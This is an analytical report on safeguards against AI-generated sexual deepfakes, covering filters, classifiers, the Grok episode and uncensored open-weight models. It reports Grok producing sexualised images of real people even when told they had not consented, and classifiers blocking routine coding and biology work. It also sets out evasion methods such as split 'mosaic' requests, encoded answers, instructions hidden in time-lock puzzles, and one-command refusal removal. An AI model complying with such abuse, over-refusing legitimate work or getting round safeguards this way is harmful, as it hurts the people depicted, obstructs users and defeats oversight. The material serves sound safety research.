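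The checker also missed some of the sexual images it was meant to block. An embedding summarises a whole picture, so a sexual detail in a busy scene may not bring the picture close enough to a forbidden concept to be blocked. With one such scene, explicit pictures got past the checker about half the time.

The checker also blocked eight of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. When the researchers replaced him with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. Nobody had put Trump on a list, but CLIP placed pictures of him near the sexual concepts, which the developers could have discovered only by testing.

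Large providers have since moved to trained classifiers. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all described screening their traffic. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, a model that reasons about a case before judging it, is too slow and expensive to run on everything, so smaller classifiers select what it assesses. It sometimes runs separately from the conversation so the user doesn't have to wait.

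In *Unmoderated by Design*, written for AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) used a language model to review the code of the most popular generative demos on Hugging Face. Only 3% showed evidence of checking their output, typically with Stable Diffusion's 2022 checker, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture.

### What a word list misses in a general model

Abusive and legitimate requests to a photo editor use the same words. A blocklist that included "shorter skirt" or "swimwear" would make the editor useless to a clothes shop.

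An abusive request may contain no words for a filter to check. In a virtual fitting room, the customer may upload a photo of a person and a photo of a garment without typing anything. A classifier that receives both photos can detect that the garment is lingerie, but neither it nor a blocklist can tell from the photos whether the customer uploaded a picture of herself or of her neighbour.

A word list would also have to cover many languages. In one week, Bouchaud and Semenzin logged requests in 33 languages on their own image-editing demos. A translated list would need slang and every inflected form of every verb. It could also block harmless requests, because some ordinary words in one language are obscene in another. Embeddings and classifiers work better because models trained on many languages can connect words with the same meaning.

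Users can also split a task into several requests. A filter that checks each request separately may approve them all without checking the combined result. Other kinds of filters share this weakness with word lists, and it is part of a theoretical case against filtering in general.

### What the theory rules out

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes filters that check for a pattern from filters that judge meaning. A pattern filter can always give a definite answer, because a text either contains a listed word or doesn't. But someone can express a forbidden meaning without matching the pattern. The paper argues that judging meaning also has limits.

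Its first argument concerns computer programs, which language models can write. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will behave in a forbidden way, so no filter can flag all malware without also flagging some harmless programs. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly cover real ones, but they point out that detecting viruses is hard in practice anyway.

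The second argument does apply to texts of limited length. It makes two assumptions:

- The model can follow any instructions for putting its answer into a reversible code.
- If the filter forbids a text, it must also forbid every coded version that the user can decode.

For any harmless text and any forbidden one, some reversible code swaps them, so the harmless text could be the forbidden one encoded. A filter that doesn't know which codes the user can undo must therefore forbid the harmless text too. The same reasoning applies to every other text, so the filter must forbid everything or allow everything.

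The proof is sound, but it sets a standard that no provider would try to meet. By that standard, a bread recipe is suspect because some code could turn it into a bomb recipe. In practice, as Glukhov and colleagues concede, attackers rarely know in advance which outputs a filter will allow, so they must choose a code without knowing whether its output will pass. The proof also applies only to a filter that checks the answer alone. A filter that also checks the request may notice the instructions for the code, although the researchers argue that if those instructions amount to a complicated program, running them may be the only way to find out what they do.

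Glukhov and colleagues' third and most practical argument concerns what they call a mosaic prompt, in which a user asks for permitted pieces in separate conversations and assembles them into something forbidden. Their example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Its individual functions can be harmless, and many ordinary programs contain similar ones. Mosaic prompts defeat both pattern filters and meaning filters, provided the user knows or can learn how the pieces fit together. A provider could prevent this by allowing only approved requests and answers, but the model would lose most of what makes it useful. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem, by controlling who has access and monitoring what users do over time.

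Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, examine filters that use much less compute than the model they protect. Nearly every commercial filter has to, because one that used as much as the model would double the compute needed for each answer. The paper also assumes that the filter sits outside the model, without full access to its weights.

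Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of locking a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computing. In one version, the solver squares a number repeatedly and finds the remainder when the result is divided by n, the product of two secret primes. Suppose n is 77, the starting number is 2 and the solver must square ten times. Someone who doesn't know the factors has to do the squarings one after another, because nobody knows a shortcut for large n. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can therefore reduce the exponent from 1,024 to 4 and get the answer, 16, almost at once. Real puzzles use much larger numbers and far more squarings.

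An attacker can encrypt a harmful instruction using the answer to a puzzle as the key, then hide the puzzle and the encrypted text in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, read the instruction and follow it, but a much faster filter doesn't. Ball and colleagues prove that, if such puzzles exist, then for some models no fast outside filter can tell these prompts from innocent ones.

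Those models have to be specially built to find and solve the puzzles. The paper admits that their behaviour may be contrived, but points out that attacks which looked artificial in cryptography have later caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. This is a good reason not to promise perfect safety, but it doesn't show how often a filter would fail on the requests that a real service receives.

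The paper's result on filtering outputs covers cases where the harm in an answer is very hard to detect, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. The result matters less for nudity, because a classifier can usually recognise a naked person.

Neither paper estimates what ordinary users would do. A teenager who uploads a classmate's photo and types a one-sentence request is not going to encrypt the request. A filter that stopped every plain request would probably stop most people like him, even if a cryptographer could defeat it. The theory matters more if a skilled user finds a simple way around the filter and posts it on a forum, where unskilled users can copy it.

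### A million requests

An accurate filter can still be wrong most of the times it flags a request, even if nobody tries to evade it. Suppose a general assistant receives a million requests, of which 100 are abusive. A filter that catches 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others would flag 95 abusive requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. On a service where 90% of requests are abusive, almost all of the same filter's flags would be correct.

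| | General assistant | Service used mostly for abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive requests | 100 | 900,000 |
| Other requests | 999,900 | 100,000 |
| Abusive requests caught | 95 | 855,000 |
| Abusive requests missed | 5 | 45,000 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 9% | 99.99% |

The difference comes entirely from the base rate, the share of requests that are abusive. If b is the base rate, c the share of abuse the filter catches and f the share of innocent requests it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is bc / (bc + (1 − b)f). When b is very small, f must be even smaller for at least half the flags to be correct. On the general assistant, the filter could wrongly flag only about one innocent request in 10,500.

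How much harm false alarms do depends on how the assistant responds to a flagged request. If it asks 1,000 users out of a million to rephrase, few will mind much. If it closes their accounts or reports them to the police, it will wrong ten innocent people for every abuser it catches.

On the service used mostly for abuse, the filter's weakness is that it misses 45,000 abusive requests. Blocking the whole site would stop those, but it would also stop 100,000 other requests. This is why a blocklist can be reasonable for a dedicated nudifier and absurd for ChatGPT. Some general tools fall in between. Bouchaud and Semenzin ran demos that they had not advertised as sexual, and 73% of the requests were sexual.

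A second check can help a lot when abuse is rare. If a second, equally accurate filter reviewed only the flagged requests and its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's, the general assistant would have about 90 hits and one false alarm. In practice, similar filters tend to make similar mistakes, so the improvement is smaller.

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has described a check that would be far too inaccurate to block requests on its own. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, telling the model to rate the conversation's safety and its priority for human review. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the check flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If it performed equally well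 on the requests in the example, it would catch 78 of the 100 abusive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

It is still useful for sorting conversations, because reviewers can start with the highest-priority ones. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. The percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they exclude abuse that both classifiers miss.

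### Classifiers trained on written rules

The best reply to all these objections is that trained classifiers do far better than lists. Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed. The rules for chemical weapons allow explanations of household chemicals and school chemistry, and forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The same chemical's name can appear in both allowed and forbidden requests.

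A language model then wrote example requests across these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers had examples translated, paraphrased or disguised with known jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards. They used these examples and answers to train one classifier for the input and another for the output. The output classifier updates its score as the answer appears and can stop the answer partway through.

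The researchers invited 405 people to break an early version and offered rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that worked on nearly all the forbidden questions. But this version refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version refused more than 95% of the jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. The strongest human testing was therefore done on a different system from the one with the acceptable refusal rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that someone did find one universal jailbreak during a bounty programme.

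*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes two weaknesses of the first design. Testers could split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, much as Glukhov and colleagues had predicted, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the question. Such tricks often made the model worse at its task. On a test of graduate-level science, one reduced its accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another to 49%. A cleverer disguise may reduce accuracy less.

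The replacement checks the answer together with the request, in two stages to keep costs down. First, a probe screens all traffic. The probe is a very small classifier that uses numbers the model has already calculated while writing its answer. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to refuse. Because the probe uses the model's internal activity, Ball and colleagues' proof about outside filters doesn't directly apply to it, but it may still be possible to beat.

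The researchers compared four versions. Compute use is relative to the older design, and a high-risk flaw is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk flaws found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
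| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large. The evidence that the newer systems are safer than the older design is fairly convincing, but testers found too few flaws in the three newer systems to rank them reliably. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme did find some for the version without a probe, using considerable effort and automated tools.

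A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests. Serious attempts to get help with such weapons are presumably much rarer, so most of the 500 are probably false alarms, as the base-rate calculation would predict. Few companies would consider that too many false alarms in exchange for protection against a nerve agent.

Filters disrupt more legitimate work when the forbidden subject is broader. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. The system passed flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. This happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, a figure that isn't comparable with 0.05% of requests because one session can contain many requests. Users still noticed. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 55.56% on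 a graduate-level science test with these safeguards in effect, down from 93.18%.

Some of the false alarms would have been familiar to Rockwell. it-daily's *False Positives* cites developer reports that words such as "security", "unsafe" and "hook" in prompts or project files could trigger the classifier. "Unsafe" is a standard keyword in the programming language Rust. Evidently, a trained classifier can behave much like a word list when its developers set it to be very cautious.

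Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately gave its classifiers a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that they block anyway. After Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases, but flagged more routine coding as a result. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

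Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company then reduced some of the false alarms by rewriting the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, with advice from experts, and retraining the classifier. These changes cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. The company expected users to see far fewer switches on everyday health questions, such as how to interpret lab results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, including those from legitimate researchers.

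*Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the same two-stage design in the later Claude Opus 5, which switches to a weaker model for cybersecurity less often than Fable 5 does. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, which is better at hacking, but says there are fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

Anthropic also tried hiding one filter, which covered requests about developing advanced language models. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), the company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because attackers can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. But users can't object to a hidden filter that affects them by mistake. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that hiding the filter was the wrong trade-off, and made it visible.

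These results don't transfer directly to fake nudes, because Anthropic's classifiers mostly judge text about specialised subjects. The provider of a photo editor has an easier task in one respect, because it can check the finished picture for nudity however the user phrased the request. Pictures of people in swimwear are harder to judge, because they don't show whether the person consented.

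## Do the safeguards of hosted assistants hold?

Besides using a classifier, a company that runs its own model can train the model to refuse abusive requests and can suspend accounts with a history of making them. Because the model runs on the company's servers, an improvement can reach every user within hours.

A blanket rule also avoids the question of consent. In a January 2026 test, ChatGPT told Bloomberg that it couldn't edit photos of real people to put them in sexualised clothing, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

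Safeguards should therefore work better in a hosted assistant than almost anywhere else. The largest public test of that idea began in December 2025, when users of the social network X found that Grok would make harmful edits to other people's photos.

### How the images spread on X

In August 2025, xAI added a "spicy mode" to Grok's website for making adult content, including full nudity, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Grok also has a public account on X. Anyone can reply to someone else's post containing a woman's photo, mention the account and ask it to change the photo. Grok posts the result in the same thread, where the woman, her friends and her employer can see it.

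Requests to undress women this way increased during December. On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

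The Star describes a 23-year-old student who had posted a photo of herself with her boyfriend in a bar. One stranger had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another asked for something more revealing. She and her friends reported the pictures to X but got no response. A costume performer said she had posted a warning that she didn't consent to any edits and had blocked Grok's account, but neither worked. Other women complained to Grok. Its replies often included an apology and a promise to remove the images, but many stayed up.

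Musk responded by threatening users, writing on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X had the information to pursue them. For *Grok’d*, analysts at the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a nonprofit that investigates online abuse, collected 1,625 abusive requests from one hour on 7 January. They found at least a rough location for 16 of the 20 most prolific accounts, which were spread across at least ten countries.

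Suspending the heaviest users would have left many others. For *Grok Unleashed*, an earlier AI Forensics report, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 of Grok's images and found that 8,500 people had requested them, an average of just over two each. The collection was incomplete, so the real average was probably higher, but the requests clearly didn't come from just a few heavy users.

### Four attempts to count the images

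Bouchaud gathered the 20,000 images without filtering for content, had a Google model describe each one, and checked 100 by hand. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed 24 hours of posts from Grok's account. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual, and then reviewed a selection themselves. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online abuse and campaigns against it, classified a random sample of 20,000 images and extrapolated to the total.

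| Researchers | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% of images |
| Oh | 24 hours on 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million, or 41% of images |
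| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Men, women or children in sexual positions or revealing clothing, including swimwear | About 3 million, or 65% of images |

These figures are closer when averaged over the periods they cover, at about 8,300 images an hour for Conger and colleagues and about 11,400 for CCDH. CCDH's figure is higher partly because it included men and children, and the journalists deliberately made a conservative estimate.

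CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, the true total could be about a fifth higher or lower through sampling error alone, even if CCDH classified every image correctly.

None of the four counts measures how many images were non-consensual. CCDH did not assess consent, as Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out, and some people asked Grok for pictures of themselves, though they were probably a minority. The Guardian reported that nearly three-quarters of about 500 posts examined by a Trinity College Dublin researcher were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok came from someone other than the original poster, though this includes people who were only asking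 a question.

According to Oh, the other top five websites for such images averaged 79 new ones an hour. Many of Grok's pictures showed women in bikinis, so they were probably milder than what those sites publish. Still, the difference in volume is good evidence that convenience matters. Grok was free and already in people's feeds, so nobody had to find or pay for a nudifier.

### What xAI changed and what testers found

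On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. Subscribers could still ask for the same pictures, however, and AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and almost all of them afterwards. CIR saw one advantage in the change, because billing details make abusers easier to identify and bans harder to evade. But unless X uses those details to act against abusers, the restriction only means that they have to pay.

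About a week later, X said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". In late December, about half of the account's images sampled by AI Forensics showed people in minimal attire, but on 13 and 14 January fewer than 10% did. This drop came before X's announcement, which AI Forensics dates to the 15th, so X may have introduced the safeguard before announcing it, or the paywall may have driven away many of the people who wanted such pictures. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

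X also promised limits by country. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, it blocked generated images of people in revealing clothing wherever they were illegal, in addition to its worldwide rule on altered photos. It didn't name the places. These limits depend on where the user is, so they do little for a woman whose country bans the images if the man making them lives where they are legal.

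Reuters tested Grok's chatbot after these announcements. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and each other, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, and 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. The compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests the drop could easily be chance.

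The reporters often told Grok that the person in the photo had not consented. In 31 of the first 45 successful requests, they also said that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they said that they would use the picture to degrade the person. A model usually can't tell whether someone has consented, but Grok made pictures even when the reporters told it that the person had not.

In early February, The Verge reported that Grok seemed to have stopped undressing women in some cases but would still undress a man. The reporter uploaded photos of himself to the Grok app, the website and the chatbot on X, and all three complied, according to ProPakistani's *Grok is Still Undressing People After Facing Bans, Just Not Women* (2026). If xAI had taught the model not to sexualise photos of real people, the subject's sex shouldn't have mattered. This looks more like a patch for the cases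 that caused the most outrage.

By April, Grok's phone apps refused to undress women in the Tech Transparency Project's test photos. But in June, WIRED searched Grok's website and found dozens of sexualised images and videos of famous women, including the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some of the material was photorealistic, and some became unavailable after WIRED asked about it. Users had learned to describe what they wanted indirectly, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026).

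The same article reports preliminary findings from Canada's privacy commissioner, who said xAI may have broken federal privacy law by not building in adequate safeguards from the start. The commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked. Because the testers used different requests, a refusal in one test does not contradict a success in another, but the two results suggest that xAI had fixed particular requests more thoroughly than the underlying behaviour.

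### One model behind several products

People could reach xAI's image tools through Grok's public account on X, the chatbot inside X, the phone app, the website and apps made by other developers. The January restrictions were strictest on the public account, where journalists could see and count the results. Conger and colleagues noted that the restrictions did not apply to the phone app or the website, which still let people make sexual content in private.

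CIR's analysts visited Grok's website while X's paywall was in force. They didn't need to log in, enter a bank card or prove their age, and one of them was able to alter a childhood photo of themselves so that it showed them in a bikini. According to AI Forensics, the website also produced far more explicit material than the account on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. Other developers' apps were another gap, as the Tokyo developer's chatbot showed in April.

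A provider can avoid these gaps by building the safeguard into the model, or by running the same check on every request, whichever product it comes from. xAI may have had reasons to treat its products differently. An adult who makes a fictional nude on a private website isn't harming anyone, which could justify looser rules for images of invented people, but not for uploaded photos of real people, who can be harmed whichever product is used.

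The law had a similar gap. AI Forensics pointed out in January that the EU's Digital Services Act covered X but not Grok's website or phone apps, so pressure on X alone could leave the capability available on the website and apps. In Britain, a standalone chatbot is exempt from the Online Safety Act only if it doesn't connect users with each other, doesn't search multiple websites and can't generate pornography, according to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*. Grok's website seems to fail the last condition. But the investigation that the regulator Ofcom opened on 12 January concerns X, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

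That investigation was still open in October after nine months, far longer than the nine days in which Grok posted 4.4 million images. By then X had changed its systems to keep pornography from under-18s and users who hadn't verified their age, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom is now focusing on how X handles illegal content and complaints.

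### When Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok

By 12 January, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok altogether, in effect applying a blocklist to a general-purpose assistant. Bouchaud's figures allow a rough estimate of how much ordinary use such a block would stop. In late December, at least a quarter of the posts that mentioned Grok asked for an image, and about half the images showed someone in minimal attire. So at least one request in eight produced a sexualised picture, and a complete block would have stopped up to seven other requests for each of those. Many people were still using Grok for other purposes during the scandal over fake nudes. Bouchaud's data cover X worldwide, not these two countries, and the abusive share probably rose in January.

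The blocks, like X's limits by country, did not affect users in other countries. Blocking Grok's website alone would not have stopped its account from replying on X, and a network can't block that account without blocking all of X.

A block can still put pressure on the company. X announced its wider restrictions within days, but by then France, Britain and California had also opened investigations and the app stores were under pressure to remove Grok, so the timing doesn't show how much the blocks contributed. According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026), Indonesia had lifted its ban by the time of The Verge's tests, so access returned while Grok was still failing a simple test.

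### The same requests to other assistants

Reuters gave ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama identical or nearly identical requests, and all three declined every time. This is the most useful comparison available because the requests were closely matched and the reporters did not try to disguise them.

A small test with no failures doesn't rule out many failures in a large service. Even if the reporters tried all 98 of their requests on each assistant, finding no failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. If a million people made such requests, that rate could produce 30,000 pictures.

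The safeguards of Grok's rivals have sometimes failed. Users got bikini pictures out of ChatGPT and Gemini in December 2025, and Gemini gave mixed results when WIRED tested it in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude all refused WIRED's requests. In July, the security company Mindgard got past the image safeguards of both ChatGPT and Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026).

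CIR says ChatGPT and Google's image tool Nano Banana have been "far less visibly abused at scale". The word "visibly" matters because Grok posted its pictures in public, where Oh and the others could count them. ChatGPT and Gemini answer in private, so nobody outside OpenAI and Google can make the same count. The refusal tests are strong evidence that these assistants handle plain requests much better than Grok did, but the tests don't measure how much abuse still happens on them.

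### Did the safeguards fail, or did xAI choose weak ones?

State prosecutors blame xAI's choices. In January, 35 attorneys general wrote to the company that other AI platforms had similar problems but that Grok "merits special attention", according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. Virginia and Oregon sued in November. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Virginia's complaint calls Grok's weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature" and accuses the companies of removing standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product.

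On 1 December, New Mexico sued Musk personally as well as his companies. Its complaint alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children living in the state and that the companies ignored years of warnings, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). The courts have not yet tested these allegations. The company replied to the November suits that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place on Grok, and that anyone who tries to make them should be prosecuted.

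Other evidence also suggests that xAI could have done more. Its standing instructions to Grok strictly prohibited helping anyone who clearly intended to create child sexual abuse material. But they also told the model to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women, according to Briefly's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica. That is a poor default for a public account that edits strangers' photos, though it may be a sensible way to avoid blocking harmless requests, such as one for a picture of a teenager playing football.

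Even a keyword list might have helped. More than half of the requests that CIR collected used similar or repeated phrases with no purpose beyond nudification and degradation, and CIR thinks X could have blocked these without much effect on other users. CIR searched by keyword, so its sample exaggerates how repetitive the requests were, and users would soon have reworded them. But an imperfect filter could still have stopped thousands of people from submitting the same sentence.

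On 7 and 8 January, Musk published or reshared at least 30 posts celebrating Grok's users and features, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. X introduced its paywall on 9 January.

The Grok episode mainly shows that the company behind it chose weak safeguards. Three competitors refused the requests that Grok accepted, and the share of revealing pictures on X fell from half to under a tenth in about two weeks once the company acted. Mindgard's and WIRED's results show that people who put in some effort can still get past better safeguards, which is a separate problem and harder to fix. That problem matters less for the number of images, because nearly everyone on X had simply asked for them. AI Forensics stresses that users did not have to circumvent anything.

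Voluntary safeguards protect people only if every popular assistant has them. A woman gains little from ChatGPT's refusals if the man with her photo can open Grok instead, and one careless provider was enough to produce at least 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days. This is a strong argument for legally required minimum safeguards, though the EU's new ban would not cover most of the bikini pictures.

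The cost of weak safeguards may now be giving companies more reason to strengthen them. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, and the number of violations is to be settled at trial. In May, SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI, told prospective investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, including some about Grok.

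## Can safeguards survive once model weights are public?

xAI could restrict Grok within days because every request passed through its servers. If it had published the weights of Grok's image model a month earlier, anyone with a copy could have ignored the new rules.

A person who runs a downloaded model doesn't send requests to its developer, so the developer can't screen them, notice a pattern in them or close the person's account. The developer can't recall the copy either. Safeguards in the code around the model, such as Stable Diffusion's safety checker, work only if the user leaves them in. For this reason, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes filters as often ineffective for open models, although filters on hosted models make fake nudes harder to get.

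Once a model's weights are public, the safeguards that remain are those in the weights. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, or try to keep it from learning how to fulfil them. Refusals are easy to remove, while missing knowledge seems to take more work to restore, though researchers disagree about how much.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

Fine-tuning continues the small adjustments that set a model's weights during its original training. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, so most hobbyists use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers. Suppose part of a model is a table of weights, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. LoRA might train a table B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and a table A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a table the same size as W, and the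 model uses W + BA in place of W. Ordinary fine-tuning would adjust about 16.8 million numbers, whereas LoRA adjusts 131,072, less than 1% as many.

The extra numbers in a LoRA fit in a small file that works with any copy of the original model. They can add a drawing style, a face, or a habit of answering requests that the model used to refuse. Training a LoRA of one person's face can take as little as 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, judging by the tutorials and model descriptions that Hawkins and colleagues read.

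### Why refusals are easier to remove than knowledge

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Its developer usually adds refusals afterwards, in a much shorter stage of fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin layer on top of them, and a little more fine-tuning can bring a hidden ability back. Someone who wants to remove a refusal therefore doesn't have to teach the model anything about the forbidden subject.

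Qi and colleagues described this weakness in a 2023 paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* A company that adapts a model for a harmless job can therefore weaken its refusals by accident. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

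Until November 2025, removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of how these models work. Then the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released a free tool that does it with a single command (10a Labs, *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 2026).

Removing safety training affects some models more than others. In September 2026 Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a recent open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Without its safety training, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests, Stokel-Walker reports. A 2025 study by Sokhansanj, cited by 10a Labs, covered thousands of altered models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. A model that complies can still give a wrong answer, because removing its refusals doesn't add knowledge of the subject.

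### How many altered models circulate

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for language models that people had deliberately stripped of their safeguards. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, people published 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory and can run on ordinary home computers. They published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the single-command tool came out and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

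An earlier study, Lin and colleagues' *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 such models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. A few popular models account for much of that average, since even the tenth most popular had 2.6 million downloads. Hugging Face had marked only 16.52% of the models as not suitable for all audiences. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026, more than 6,500 models had tags showing that their safeguards had been removed.

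These counts don't form a trend, because each was made with a different method and only 10a Labs separated originals from copies. 10a Labs also used a language model to sort its results and didn't check the sorting against human judgement. But all three counts are in the thousands, so a user who wants a model without refusals doesn't need to alter one.

The copies also make removal less effective. Each original had an average of 2.4 compressed copies, and the originals and copies mostly came from different people. If Hugging Face deletes an original, the copies remain under other accounts and on other sites. One account with 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, but 10a Labs says the models still exist elsewhere.

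Three accounts had made 52% of all the compressed copies, and 10a Labs calls this the narrowest point in the supply. The research on spam showed that a concentrated supply is a good chokepoint only if replacements are hard to find. Compressing a model takes no special permission or bank account, so other users could take over from these three. Acting against the three accounts would be an obvious step for Hugging Face, but it would probably cause only a few months' inconvenience.

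Hugging Face does remove some altered models. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had explicitly advertised for cyberattacks. The same account still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards, and other users were advertising models for the same purpose. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only one. Its policy prohibits models designed for attacks, but a model with no refusals may also appeal to a novelist or a security tester. Moderators therefore have little besides the description to judge a model's purpose by, and its maker can change the description without changing the model.

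### Training refusals to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. One method, called circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material while leaving its other processing intact. Another, latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke harmful answers, then trains the model not to give them.

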